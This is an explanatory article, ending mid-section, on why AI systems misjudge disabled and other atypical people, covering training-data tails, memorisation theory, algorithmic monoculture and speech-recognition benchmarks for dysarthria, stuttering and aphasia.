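# How AI systems misjudge people unlike those they were trained on: disability, testing and human fallback

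## What it means to be far from the training data, and why disability is the hard case

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to transcribe speech, match faces to identity documents, rank job applicants and help set how much care a disabled person receives. Most of these systems learn from records of other people, and they tend to make more mistakes about anyone those records hardly cover. Disabled people are the best documented case. Their speech, movement, timing or life history often differs from the usual pattern, and the differences vary greatly from one disabled person to the next.

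Jutta Treviranus, who founded and directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, traces her alarm about this to a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards with her feet. In *We Count*, a talk from the COVID-19 pandemic, Treviranus described testing in 2015 how several machine-learning models for automated vehicles would respond to her friend crossing an intersection. All of them would have proceeded and run her over. The developers told Treviranus to come back when the models had matured and had been trained on more examples of wheelchair users in intersections. When she did, the newer models made the same decision "with greater confidence". Her explanation was that the extra data had made them confident that people in wheelchairs move forward.

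This is an anecdote, and its details vary between tellings. In a podcast interview, This is HCD's *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026), Treviranus dated the test to 2013 and said that a Ministry of Transportation had asked for it. She also said that some developers had oversampled the wheelchair data to give it extra weight, and that other people often retell the story inaccurately. Her older account, *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (Treviranus, 2017), concerns a man named Adam who has cerebral palsy. It reports no test, only a prediction that machines would understand him no better than strangers, who mean well but grab his wheelchair, turn it round and push him back to the pavement. In *Addressing Disability & Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for a US disability-rights organisation, Moura (2022) calls the evidence anecdotal and describes a single model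 that failed to recognise the woman as a person at all. None of these accounts names the models or gives a confidence score, so the story cannot show how often driving systems fail with wheelchair users. Finding that out requires measured tests of pedestrian detection.

The anecdote describes a plausible mechanism. Suppose a program only counts which way wheelchair users travel, and estimates probabilities from those counts using a textbook formula, Laplace's rule of succession. If it has seen *n* wheelchair users, all moving forward, it gives the next one a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) of moving backward. After 8 examples that is 1 in 10, and after 998 it is 1 in 1,000. The friend moves exactly as she did before, but the program now rates her way of moving a hundred times less likely. Real driving models are far more complicated, though complexity alone does not remove the problem. Adding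 examples of people who travel backward would fix the toy program. The anecdote is therefore an argument against adding more of the same data, which is a narrower point than people often take from it.

### Training distributions and their tails

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a speech recogniser, developers collect recordings with correct transcripts, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output closely matches the transcripts. They then use the program on new voices. The training distribution is the range and frequency of cases in the examples. Its tail is the rare cases at the edge, and an atypical person is someone whose data fall in the tail. OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026) uses "outlier" in much the same way, for a person whose data lie outside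 or at the edge of the examples a model learns from. The term describes the data and implies nothing about the person's ability or worth.

The first research papers on what this means for disability came from two technology companies. At IBM, Trewin (2018) wrote in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* that researchers had found gender, race and age discrimination in machine-learning models but had not yet explored disability. At Microsoft Research, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) went through the main classes of AI system in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* and considered whose body, voice or habits each might fail to handle. They had evidence for some of these failures, but many of the others were hypotheses, worded with "may" or "is likely", which they asked other researchers to test.

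A person can be far from the training data in several ways. One is that their speech or photographs differ from the examples the system learned from. People with dysarthria, a speech disability, have weak or poorly coordinated muscles that blur the sounds they make. Guo and colleagues noted that object recognisers learn mostly from pictures taken by sighted people, and that error rates often rise on pictures by blind people, which tend to be blurred, poorly framed or taken at odd angles.

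A person's behaviour or circumstances can also set them apart. Trewin gives the example of an online test that uses response time as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for skill. An applicant who uses a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, may take longer for reasons unrelated to their answers, especially if the designers did not make the test accessible. The specification from OCAD University describes a model that works well for applicants with common employment records but poorly for a disabled person whose record has gaps.

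How far a person is from the training data always depends on the system. A blind applicant may have a voice that any speech recogniser handles easily but a test-taking rhythm that is absent from the scoring model's training data.

### Why disability resists the usual remedy

When a system does badly on people who share a characteristic, the standard response is to measure its error on that subgroup and then collect more data from them. Sometimes this works very well. Trewin recounts that after researchers found that commercial face-analysis systems had much higher error rates for black women than for white men, IBM balanced its training data and cut the disparity by an order of magnitude.

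That remedy requires a group whose members resemble one another in the data. Trewin argues that no short list of values can capture disability. It differs from person to person in many ways, someone can have several disabilities at once, and each may be mild or severe and may change over the years. If a form listed only ten kinds of impairment and recorded each as absent, mild, moderate or severe, it would allow 4¹⁰ combinations, slightly more than a million. Most would never occur, but those that did would still divide a large population into very small groups. Trewin cites a US Census Bureau estimate that one American in five has some form of disability, but a particular type at a particular severity may be very rare.

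Even one person's data may vary. Guo and colleagues point out that fatigue can change how someone performs a gesture, and that the timing of medication can make a tremor better or worse within a single day. People who nominally have the same disability also differ from one another. The AI Now Institute (2019), which studies the social effects of AI, stressed that race, class and gender give them very different lives. Disability is a severe case of a general difficulty, since every category of people contains variety. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) suggests that non-binary and Indigenous people may also form unusually heterogeneous groups.

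Common machine learning practices make the problem worse. Developers often treat outlying records as noise and discard them. Even if they keep the records, Trewin notes, there may be too few for people with a given type and severity of disability to show a pattern. A model complex enough to accommodate these people may overfit, meaning that it fits chance details of its training examples and does worse on new cases. Developers therefore prefer simpler models, whose predictions for outliers may be poor.

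Treviranus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference*, goes further than Trewin and argues that a model will favour the statistical average even when disabled people have full proportional representation in its training data. She describes people's needs as a "human starburst", with about 80 per cent of them in the middle fifth of the space and the rest scattered far from the centre and from one another. She bases this on answers she has collected informally since 1979, so the percentages are best read as rough estimates. *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a national standard published by Accessibility Standards Canada and written by a committee that Treviranus chaired, defines "statistical discrimination" as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average, and states that proportional representation cannot fix it.

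Part of that claim is hard to dispute. If one speaker in 10,000 talks in a certain way, a perfectly representative set of 10,000 speakers will contain about one of them. But the standard goes too far when it describes statistical reasoning as "inaccurate or wrong" for people who are not statistically average, because a model can learn many patterns besides the most common one. Guo and colleagues report that the successes in recognising deaf speech had so far come from custom models for particular users. Those users still spoke very differently from the average person, but they were no longer far from the training data, which is what matters for accuracy. The same paper warns that customisation requires extra work from disabled people and may leave them in a second tier while everyone else uses a system that works by default.

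The scatter also makes unfairness hard to detect. Trewin imagines 1,000 people applying for a job, 50 of them disabled, with an AI system choosing 20 for interview. A common test of group fairness requires equal selection rates, which here means one disabled applicant on the shortlist. The employer could pass that test even if the system rejected all five applicants who use a screen reader or magnifier because of slow response times. Looking at the five separately would not settle the matter either, because even if each had the same 2 per cent chance as everybody else, the shortlist would include none of them about nine times in ten.

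The employer usually does not know who the five are. Disabled people have good reason not to disclose their disability. Trewin cites a field experiment in which cover letters that disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome drew 26 per cent fewer positive responses from employers, although neither condition was likely to affect productivity in the job. US law also bars prospective employers from asking. A system can still respond to disability when the data leaves it out, because response times and employment gaps carry traces of it. The omission mainly deprives auditors of the labels they would need to find a problem. Neglect also plays some part. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), an interview study of organisations that build AI products, found that resources on responsible AI still concentrated on race and gender and often overlooked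 disability.

### Unregistered, misjudged or suspected

Guo and colleagues classify harms by type, such as poor quality of service or unfair allocation of jobs. Asking what the system did with the person helps to trace and repair an error, and there are three broad possibilities.

The system may fail to register the person. For example, a smart speaker may not pick up the commands of someone with a speech disability, and someone who cannot move cannot use a device that accepts only gestures. The smart speaker's user at least finds out about the failure at once, whereas a pedestrian does not know that a car's detector has missed them.

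A system can also register a person and judge them wrongly. Software that infers emotion may misread an autistic applicant's face and pass the result to an automatic hiring system. Drawing on a workshop of 40 disability advocates, disabled people, researchers and practitioners, *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar risk for a highly skilled applicant whose face shows little expression. Such errors are hard to notice because the output looks like any other score, and the applicant may never learn that anything went wrong.

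Finally, a system may treat the difference itself as suspicious. Many services use the time someone takes on a task to tell humans from bots, or honest online workers from spammers. Guo and colleagues warn that such checks can flag people who use screen readers, switches or magnifiers. Workshop participants raised the example of security screening, which might mistake the altered gait of someone with a prosthesis for a sign of a hidden weapon, or a deaf signer's strong facial expressions for anger. These detectors find unusual cases, as their designers intended. The mistake is to treat unusual cases as illegitimate, and a more sensitive detector would only flag more disabled people.

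Most of these examples from 2019 are risk scenarios rather than recorded incidents. The type of failure still matters because it affects where an engineer would look for the cause. In Treviranus's telling of the wheelchair story, the models registered a wheelchair user but got her direction of travel wrong, so an engineer would look at how they predict movement. In Moura's version, the model did not detect a person, so the engineer would have to start with the detector.

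### Rarity and prejudice

A model can err because some people are rare in its training data, but it can also learn prejudice from plentiful data. Trewin observes that if a health insurer routinely denies coverage to disabled people, a model trained on its decisions will do the same, however many disabled applicants the records contain. Trewin and colleagues cite a recruiting system at Amazon that learned to mark down women's résumés, even though women are not rare in the job market.

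One way to distinguish errors due to rarity from errors due to prejudice is to ask what would happen if developers had a hundred times as many similar cases, with outcomes recorded in the same way. Errors due to rarity should shrink, but those due to prejudice would remain, and the model would probably make them with more confidence. More varied data, or a system that can recognise unfamiliar cases, would help with rarity, but correcting prejudice requires training the model on different outcomes.

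Real cases often mix rarity and prejudice. OCAD University separates errors about people who are different from bias about the groups they belong to, but also describes how people in marginalised groups are more likely to have unusual data, such as a frequently interrupted work history. The workshop's example of a deaf candidate is harder to classify. She may be the first person to apply to a firm through a sign language interpreter, and a screening model trained on the firm's current staff has no data on anyone like her. That is a problem of rarity, but if the firm has no deaf employees because its recruiters used to turn deaf applicants away, the gap in the data also results from prejudice, and collecting more of the firm's own hiring history will not fill it.

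## How training and averaging produce large errors on rare people

Developers usually judge a model by its error rate averaged over everyone in a test set. Training relies on an average too: the procedure adjusts the model to reduce its mean loss, a score for how wrong each prediction is, across all the training examples. For a population made up of *k* subgroups, the average error *R* is

*R* = *p*₁*R*₁ + *p*₂*R*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*R*ₖ

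where each *p* is a subgroup's share of the population and each *R* on the right is the error rate within that subgroup.

Suppose one subgroup makes up 0.2 per cent of the population, and a model misjudges 40 per cent of that subgroup but only 3 per cent of everyone else. The overall error rate is 0.002 × 40 + 0.998 × 3, or 3.07 per cent. It would be 3 per cent if the model did as well on the subgroup as on everyone else. In a test on 10,000 people, chance differences in who is sampled typically shift the result by about 0.17 percentage points, more than twice the difference that the subgroup makes.

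The weights also affect which changes count as improvements. A new version might cut the error for everyone else from 3 to 2.9 per cent but raise the subgroup's from 40 to 70 per cent. The average would fall to 3.03 per cent, so the new version would be better by the usual measure. Ordinary training allows such changes, though some methods train to reduce the worst-off group's error instead.

The formula shows how a 40 per cent error rate can go unnoticed, but not why the rate is so high. A flexible model with enough data could be right about nearly everyone, whatever the weights.

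### Too few examples and too simple a rule

A training set of 10,000 people would include about 20 from this subgroup. A rate estimated from 20 people has a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for 2,000 people. If those 20 people differ from one another as much as disabled people tend to, the model may have only one example of each kind of difference.

Developers usually put their preference for simpler models into practice through regularisation, which adds a penalty for complexity, so that training minimises

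error on the training examples + λ × complexity

where λ sets how heavily complexity counts. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, uses this somewhat simplified picture to explain why a regularised model leaves some examples wrong: it fits an odd example only if the drop in error outweighs the added complexity. In a set of 10,000, getting one more person right lowers the error by 0.0001, whereas a rule that corrects 1,000 similar people lowers it by 0.1. If either rule adds a penalty of 0.001, the model will gain the rule for the 1,000 and go on misjudging the one.

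The penalty guards against overfitting, since an odd example may be a clerical mistake.

### Why rare cases may need memorising

Feldman, then at Google Research, wanted to explain why the most accurate image and text classifiers seem to be trained without regard to this danger. They typically get 95 to 100 per cent of their training examples right, but often only 50 to 80 per cent of new ones. A gap that wide means they have memorised many of the training labels. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model gets the example right after training on it, but probably would not have after training on only the other examples.

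The theory treats a dataset as a mixture of many small subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. Their frequencies have a long tail, meaning that a few are common and many rare ones together make up a substantial part of the whole. In a sample of *n* examples, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. Some of these are so rare that the model will probably never be given another member, so memorising the example gains almost nothing. Others make up roughly one in *n* of the population, so more members will appear, and a model that has memorised the one example can classify them correctly. Because a single example doesn't show how rare its subpopulation is, the only way to be accurate on the more frequent of these subpopulations is to memorise all the single examples.

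Feldman proves that a model which fails to do this pays a price:

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the average share of the population that belongs to a subpopulation seen once in the sample. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*). About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only example from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common labels, the lowest achievable error is about 15 per cent, and a model that does not fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

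Limiting memorisation raises error more for some groups than for others. Feldman calculates the effect of limiting it to half its possible strength. For a group with 50,000 training examples and 5,000 subpopulations, error rises by 1.5 percentage points. With as many subpopulations but only 10,000 examples, it rises by 3.5 points. With 50,000 examples and 25,000 subpopulations, it rises by 3.1 points, so the increase can be about twice as large simply because a group's members differ more from one another. If the theory applies to data about people, disabled people should see larger increases both because they have fewer examples in the data and because they differ more from one another.

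Regularisation, compression (making a model smaller) and differential privacy (restricting how much any one person's record can influence the model) all limit how much a model can memorise. Feldman cites experiments with compression and with differential privacy in which accuracy fell most for atypical examples or poorly represented groups. A model that has memorised the records of people with rare conditions may serve them better, but it also makes it easier for an outsider to work out whose records it was trained on.

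The theory assumes that all members of a subpopulation share the same correct label, that the recorded label is probably right, and that learning one member's label improves predictions for the others. These assumptions suit photographs of birds better than job applicants, because two people who take the same unusual time over a test may differ greatly in skill. The theory also assumes that the model cannot work out the label from the rest of the data. A model with broader knowledge might be able to, and would then need fewer examples of each rare case, or none.

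Feldman describes later work with Chiyuan Zhang that provides direct evidence from images. Removing memorised images from training sets significantly lowered accuracy, and for some pairs of similar, unusual images, removing one from training made the model much less accurate on the other. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of the field, cautions that it is unclear how far theoretical results of this kind apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) is more hopeful and argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If that held for data about people, it would help someone with two uncommon disabilities whose exact combination does not appear in the data.

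### Discarded records and misleading proxies

When developers discard outlying records as noise, they may remove examples that a model needs, on Feldman's theory. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, explains why useful outliers are hard to tell from useless ones. Including a strange record strongly affects the model's prediction for that same record, whether it is a mistake or a correct description of a rare case, because little else in the data supports the prediction. The useful record can be identified only if it also improves the prediction for another case in the test set. A rare person's record can fail that check merely because the test set contains nobody like them. This is a reason to expect cleaning to do harm, but it gives no estimate of how many disabled people's records developers discard.

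Even if data cleaning keeps a rare person's record, the model can still misjudge them if the record contains a proxy that means something different for them. Trewin gives an example from outside disability. A tool for predicting the risk of child abuse relied heavily on families' use of public assistance, which is associated with poverty, so it was biased against poorer families. Guo and colleagues suggest that software could misjudge autistic people's mood or personality from their writing, as it could from their facial expressions.

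Response time, the proxy in Trewin's hiring example, shows how this works. Suppose skilled applicants average 30 seconds a question and less skilled ones average 50, so speed is a fair guide to skill among them. A skilled applicant who uses a screen reader that adds 70 seconds to each question would average 100. That measurement is accurate, but 70 of the 100 seconds have nothing to do with skill.

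### Confidence far from the data

A model is often confident even about someone very unlike the people it learned from. Suppose a graph shows each past applicant as a dot, with seconds per question along the bottom and years of experience up the side. The skilled applicants cluster around 30 seconds and the less skilled ones around 50. A simple classifier draws a vertical line between the clusters, at 40 seconds, and labels everyone to the right of it "less skilled".

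Logistic regression, a standard method, then turns distance from the line into a probability. If *d* is the number of seconds beyond the line, the probability of "less skilled" might be 1/(1 + e^(−0.2*d*)). For a typical applicant in the right-hand cloud, at 50 seconds, this gives 88 per cent. For the screen reader user, at 100 seconds, it gives 99.9994 per cent. Nobody in the training data took nearly that long, so there are no other dots nearby, but this doesn't affect the result because the formula uses only a dot's distance from the line.

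More complicated models draw curved boundaries, and an unusual person may fall close to one and get a low confidence score. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the training data included anyone similar. An ordinary classifier must also divide 100 per cent of the probability among its labels and cannot reserve any for "none of these". Having the system abstain when its confidence was low would not have stopped it from rejecting this applicant.

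### Three faults that need different remedies

Missing data, a model that cannot represent the case and a wrong target can all produce the same rejection letter.

The training set may have contained no screen reader users. If the records show which software each applicant used, and the model is flexible enough to use that information, adding screen reader users will train it to treat 100 seconds as an ordinary time for them.

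Adding examples of rare people will not help if the model cannot represent how they differ from others. If response time is its only input, a skilled applicant with a screen reader and a less skilled applicant without one may both take 100 seconds and look identical to the model. The extra examples could even make its decisions worse for everyone else. The remedy here is a different model or better inputs. Trewin similarly points out that more diverse training data can lower the overall performance of some models, and suggests building specialised models in such cases.

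The hardest fault to detect is training a model to predict the wrong thing. Suppose a model learns to predict interviewers' ratings, and the interviewers marked people down for avoiding eye contact. With plenty of data on autistic applicants, the model could predict their ratings almost perfectly and still not show how well they would do the job. More data would not fix this, because eye contact doesn't measure competence. The employer would have to predict something else, such as the quality of a work sample, or stop using the prediction.

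Adding similar cases helps to separate rarity from prejudice, and it can also help a developer tell these three faults apart. If the retrained model does better on new people of the same kind, the original model lacked data. If it cannot fit even the cases it has just trained on, the problem is in the model or its inputs. If it matches the labels very well, but someone who looks at the applicants' actual work finds that it has misjudged them, the labels are wrong, which the developer could not have discovered from the dataset alone.

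### When every institution makes the same mistake

An applicant misjudged by one employer can usually apply to another, but that helps only if the two employers make different mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes a common worry that applicants could be locked out of a whole market if every employer or lender used the same algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe Kyle Behm, whose job applications failed repeatedly. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently picked up on his mental health condition and marked him down. This is one person's experience, and the link to his condition is an inference.

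Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman make the philosophical case against such systems, which they call "algorithmic leviathans". If a single employer rejects everyone who uses a certain font, the rule is foolish, but on their view it does not wrong the applicants, who have no right to an employer that chooses efficiently. But when the same arbitrary rule governs much of the job market, the people it excludes lose a large share of their opportunities. A harm that serious needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. The argument applies even when the excluded people do not share a race, sex or disability. A system could pass standard tests of group fairness and still shut out the same few individuals everywhere.

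Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation and measure it with a ratio:

*H* = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

If two systems each fail 10 per cent of people and their errors are unrelated, both will fail the same 1 per cent of people, and *H* is 1. If they both fail the same 5 per cent instead, *H* is 5.

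The researchers tested whether shared training data raises this ratio. Using credit and census records, they trained models to predict different facts about the same person, such as employment and health insurance. They trained some sets of models on the same people's records, and in other sets gave each model its own random sample from the same source. Error rates were almost identical, but sharing records generally increased the number of people whom every model got wrong, with some exceptions. In the census data, the effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1, so an audit by race would have missed most of it. Building systems on a shared pretrained model had mixed effects. In tests on face images, models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous.

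Commercial products show the same pattern. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three products for each of three tasks, across eleven datasets and three years. On one set of spoken commands, the three products had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent. All three failed on 12.9 per cent of the recordings, compared with the 2.7 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated.

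When a product improved, cases that both its rivals also got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors it could have corrected but, on average, only 10 per cent of its gains. Some of these cases were ambiguous and would have been hard for anyone, but the products also all failed on some images that human labellers easily agreed on.

Buying language models from different companies may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of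 applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none, though some of them may have been unsuited to the job.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines where this agreement comes from. The researchers gave ten models many invented job vacancies, each with two candidates, and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the models usually preferred the other one. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, excluded 5.6 per cent of candidates. After post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants, the figure was 17.3 per cent.

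Most of the increase came from closer agreement about qualifications, which employers would presumably welcome. But the exclusion rate was 20.1 per cent for older candidates and 14.5 per cent for younger ones, and eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after post-training. All the models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so larger ones may behave differently. The experiment shows that models can come to share a bias, but it varied race, gender and age, not disability, so it doesn't show how they treat disabled applicants.

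### Human judges and a fixed number of jobs

Human judges share biases too, and sometimes agree more than machines do. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two diagnostic models on 656 images of skin lesions, and found that the dermatologists were more likely than the models to be right or wrong about the same images. The dermatologists' overlap was about the same across skin tones, but the models' was greatest on the darkest skin, where both failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than unrelated errors would predict. A comparison of only two doctors and two models is weak evidence about either group, but it does show that human judgement is not always more varied. The evidence that human decisions vary is better in hiring. Bommasani and colleagues cite a field study in which 21 per cent of firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in interview decisions,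 so an applicant who met prejudice at one firm had a fair chance of finding less of it at the next.

Hedden and Raghavan raise a different objection, that a shared algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs. If three people compete for two posts, one will miss out whether the employers use the same ranking or separate ones. If we know nothing about how the algorithms rank people, each candidate's risk is one in three either way. This is a good answer to the claim that shared algorithms must put more people out of work. It is less reassuring for an atypical person, because missing data and misleading proxies can push even separate systems towards the same mistake about them. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their answer changes once we know something about the algorithms' biases.

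In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one when the firms ranked applicants at random. When all the firms used the same language model, that person was only about twice as likely to find one. The researchers point out that this smaller advantage helps people who cannot send many applications. It also suggests that applying to more firms would do little for someone the shared model misjudges.

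The argument about a fixed number of jobs does not apply to services that everyone can use at once. When every voice assistant fails to understand the same speaker, nobody else gains access as a result.

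## Speech recognition: dysarthria, stuttering and aphasia

Speech recognition provides the most direct measurements of how AI systems handle people unlike those in their training data, because researchers can check a system's output against a correct transcript and count the words it gets wrong. Most of this research concerns dysarthria, stuttering and aphasia.

Dysarthria, the muscle disorder that blurs speech sounds, also affects the resonance, rhythm and melody of speech, according to *Time vs. Layer* (2026). It commonly accompanies Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Someone with dysarthria knows which word they want but may slur it, whisper it or say it very slowly.

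People who stutter repeat sounds or words, stretch sounds, or have blocks, when no sound comes out for a moment. Aphasia is a language disorder caused by a brain injury, often a stroke. It makes it hard to find words and put them together, so speech may contain long pauses.

### How a recogniser turns sound into words

A typical recogniser divides the audio into slices lasting a few hundredths of a second and measures the energy in each slice at different pitches. One neural network, the encoder, converts these measurements into lists of numbers that describe each sound in its context. A second network, the decoder, then writes the transcript one word or part of a word at a time. The probability it gives to a whole transcript is a product:

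P(w₁, w₂, w₃ … | audio) = P(w₁ | audio) × P(w₂ | w₁, audio) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, audio) × …

The probability the decoder gives each word depends on the sound and on the words it has already written, so it favours sequences that were common in its training data. This helps most speakers, because the decoder can fill in a mumbled word.

When speech is slurred, the sound is weaker evidence of which word was said, so a recogniser relies more on which words are likely in that position. This is easier to see in older recognisers, which scored the two separately and multiplied the scores. Suppose someone says an uncommon word, and a similar-sounding word is ten times more likely in that position. If the speech is clear, the sound may fit the correct word 50 times better, giving it a combined score five times higher. If slurring makes the sound fit only twice as well, the other word scores five times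 higher and the recogniser picks it instead.

*What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) quotes a person who stutters saying "to callier center". A leading model transcribed this as "to calgary center", replacing a rare name with a well-known one.

Repetitions cause errors even when the encoder captures them correctly, because word fragments rarely appear in ordinary text. Another speaker in the same study said "bur bureaucratic stuff", and the model transcribed this as "your bureaucratic self".

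During a long pause, a speech recogniser's decoder may keep producing text even though there is nothing to transcribe. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains why this happens in Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open recogniser. Whisper's decoder learned to produce fluent text, and it continues to do so when the audio contains little information. To produce nothing, it has to stop generating, which it does badly.

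### Counting the errors

The standard measure is word error rate (WER). A scoring program finds the smallest number of changes that would turn the correct transcript, called the reference, into the system's version, and divides by the length of the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words and N the number of words in the reference.

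*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference transcript is the five words "how do you spell exercise". One system produced "how do you feel exercise", with one substitution, so its WER is 1/5, or 20 per cent. Another produced "how to spell exercise", substituting "to" for "do" and dropping "you", so its WER is 2/5, or 40 per cent. Most people would understand the second version, despite its higher WER, and be baffled by the first.

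The researchers also calculated a semantic score, fitted to human ratings of how well a transcript keeps the speaker's meaning. The first version scored about 42 out of 100 and the second about 90. Over whole test sets, though, WER and the semantic score ranked systems in nearly the same order (correlation −0.96). WER is therefore a reasonable way to compare systems, but a poor guide to whether a transcript keeps the meaning of a particular sentence.

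### The 2025 challenge

For years researchers had very little impaired speech to train on. Zheng and colleagues note that from 2008 to 2023 the largest public English collection suitable for standardised tests held 22 hours of speech from 16 people. Over that period the best error rates fell by a factor of five for speakers without dysarthria and by a factor of three for speakers with it.

The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, set out to close the gap by recording disabled volunteers and sharing the recordings with developers. Its 2025 challenge used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. The organisers put different people in the training and test sets, and scored only sentences whose wording did not appear in the training data. They kept the test recordings on a private server and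 ran the teams' systems there.

The baseline, Whisper large-v2 with no extra training, had a WER of 17.82 per cent on the final test. Of the 22 teams, 12 beat the baseline, and the best reached 8.11 per cent. The leading teams all fine-tuned a public recogniser, continuing its training on the project's recordings. The winners also cut long recordings into sentences and averaged the internal numbers of several versions of their model. Kaito Takahashi, whose team had a WER of about 8 per cent on one of the two tests, told the Speech Accessibility Project (2025) that the team had "only tested a simple approach" so far.

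Since fairly simple methods halved the error, much of the original problem must have been missing data. The remaining gap is large. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reports a WER of 2.3 per cent for the best system on a general benchmark. The comparison is only rough because the recordings and scoring rules differ.

Speech recognition can improve on average without improving for people with atypical speech. Zolkepli found Whisper large-v3 more accurate than the older large-v2 on a standard set of clearly read English, with a WER of 3.5 per cent against 4.5. On the challenge's final test, where both were baselines, large-v3 did worse, at 22.81 per cent against 17.82. The two models' semantic scores on that test were almost identical, however, so large-v3's extra errors may have had little effect on the meaning.

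### What 8 per cent leaves out

The winning system's accuracy varied widely among speakers with Parkinson's disease. Zheng and colleagues calculated a WER for each of them, and the average was 9.61 per cent, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 14.01 percentage points. Since a WER cannot be negative, at least one speaker must have had a WER of about 30 per cent or more to produce that much spread around that average. Results varied less among speakers with ALS, whose average WER was 5.05 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3.30 points.

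People with Parkinson's disease supplied 73.4 per cent of the training audio, because the project made most of its recordings while it was recruiting only them. That did not guarantee good results for all of them. The researchers suggest that the speakers with ALS in the test differed less from one another. Some participants were unusual even within the collection, including seven who produced extremely long sequences of stuttering.

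Insertions can push WER above 100 per cent, so the organisers capped it at 100 per cent for each utterance. If someone says "turn it off" and the system writes 12 unrelated words, it has made three substitutions and nine insertions, a WER of 400 per cent. Under the cap, this counts the same as three wrong words. The cap stops a few very bad transcripts from dominating the average, but it also hides how bad they are. Longer utterances also count for more in the average, so someone who speaks in one-word commands affects it less than someone who answers in full sentences.

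The organisers published no separate results for people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke, because there were too few of them among the 50 speakers in the final test. The 8.11 per cent includes their speech but does not show how well the system understood it.

### The 2026 challenge

The second challenge is designed to correct this imbalance. Its two hidden test sets together include speech from 66 people with ALS, 58 with cerebral palsy, 32 with Down syndrome, 24 who have had a stroke and only 13 with Parkinson's disease. The main measure is now character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. The Speech Accessibility Project chose it because it agrees better with human judgement and is sensitive to small differences in pronunciation. A new track covers live transcription and scores systems on speed and accuracy.

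The challenge is one of 16 competitions that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted for 2026. NeurIPS (2026) scheduled its competition track for 11 and 12 December. The winners depend on the second hidden test, and the organisers had not released those results when Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) described their entry in November. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* reported a character error rate of 7.81 per cent on the first hidden test, against 15.26 per cent for the official baseline. The word error rates were 11.69 and 21.53 per cent. Both word error rates are higher than their 2025 counterparts, but the new test has a very different mix of speakers, so this does not mean that recognisers have got worse.

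The team's own tests give a better idea of who benefits. They grouped 124 speakers who were not in the training data by how accurately an unmodified Whisper transcribed them, then compared another recogniser, NVIDIA's Parakeet, before and after fine-tuning. On new sentences, character errors fell by about a fifth in the easiest group, from 2.4 to 1.9 per cent, and by about two-fifths in the hardest group, from 51.9 to 30.6 per cent. More data helped the people who most needed it, but the model still got nearly a third of their characters wrong. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether people could use such transcripts in practice.

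The team also tried many smaller changes to the system. Several did not change the overall score but gave worse results for slow or severely affected speakers. The team noticed this only because it checked the speakers who were hardest to recognize separately.

### Words that nobody spoke

An ordinary recognition error distorts something the speaker said, but a hallucination is fluent text that nothing in the recording supports, and it can run to whole sentences. The best-known study of this problem is *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers divided interviews with 437 people, some with aphasia and some without, into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's hosted Whisper service in April and May 2023.

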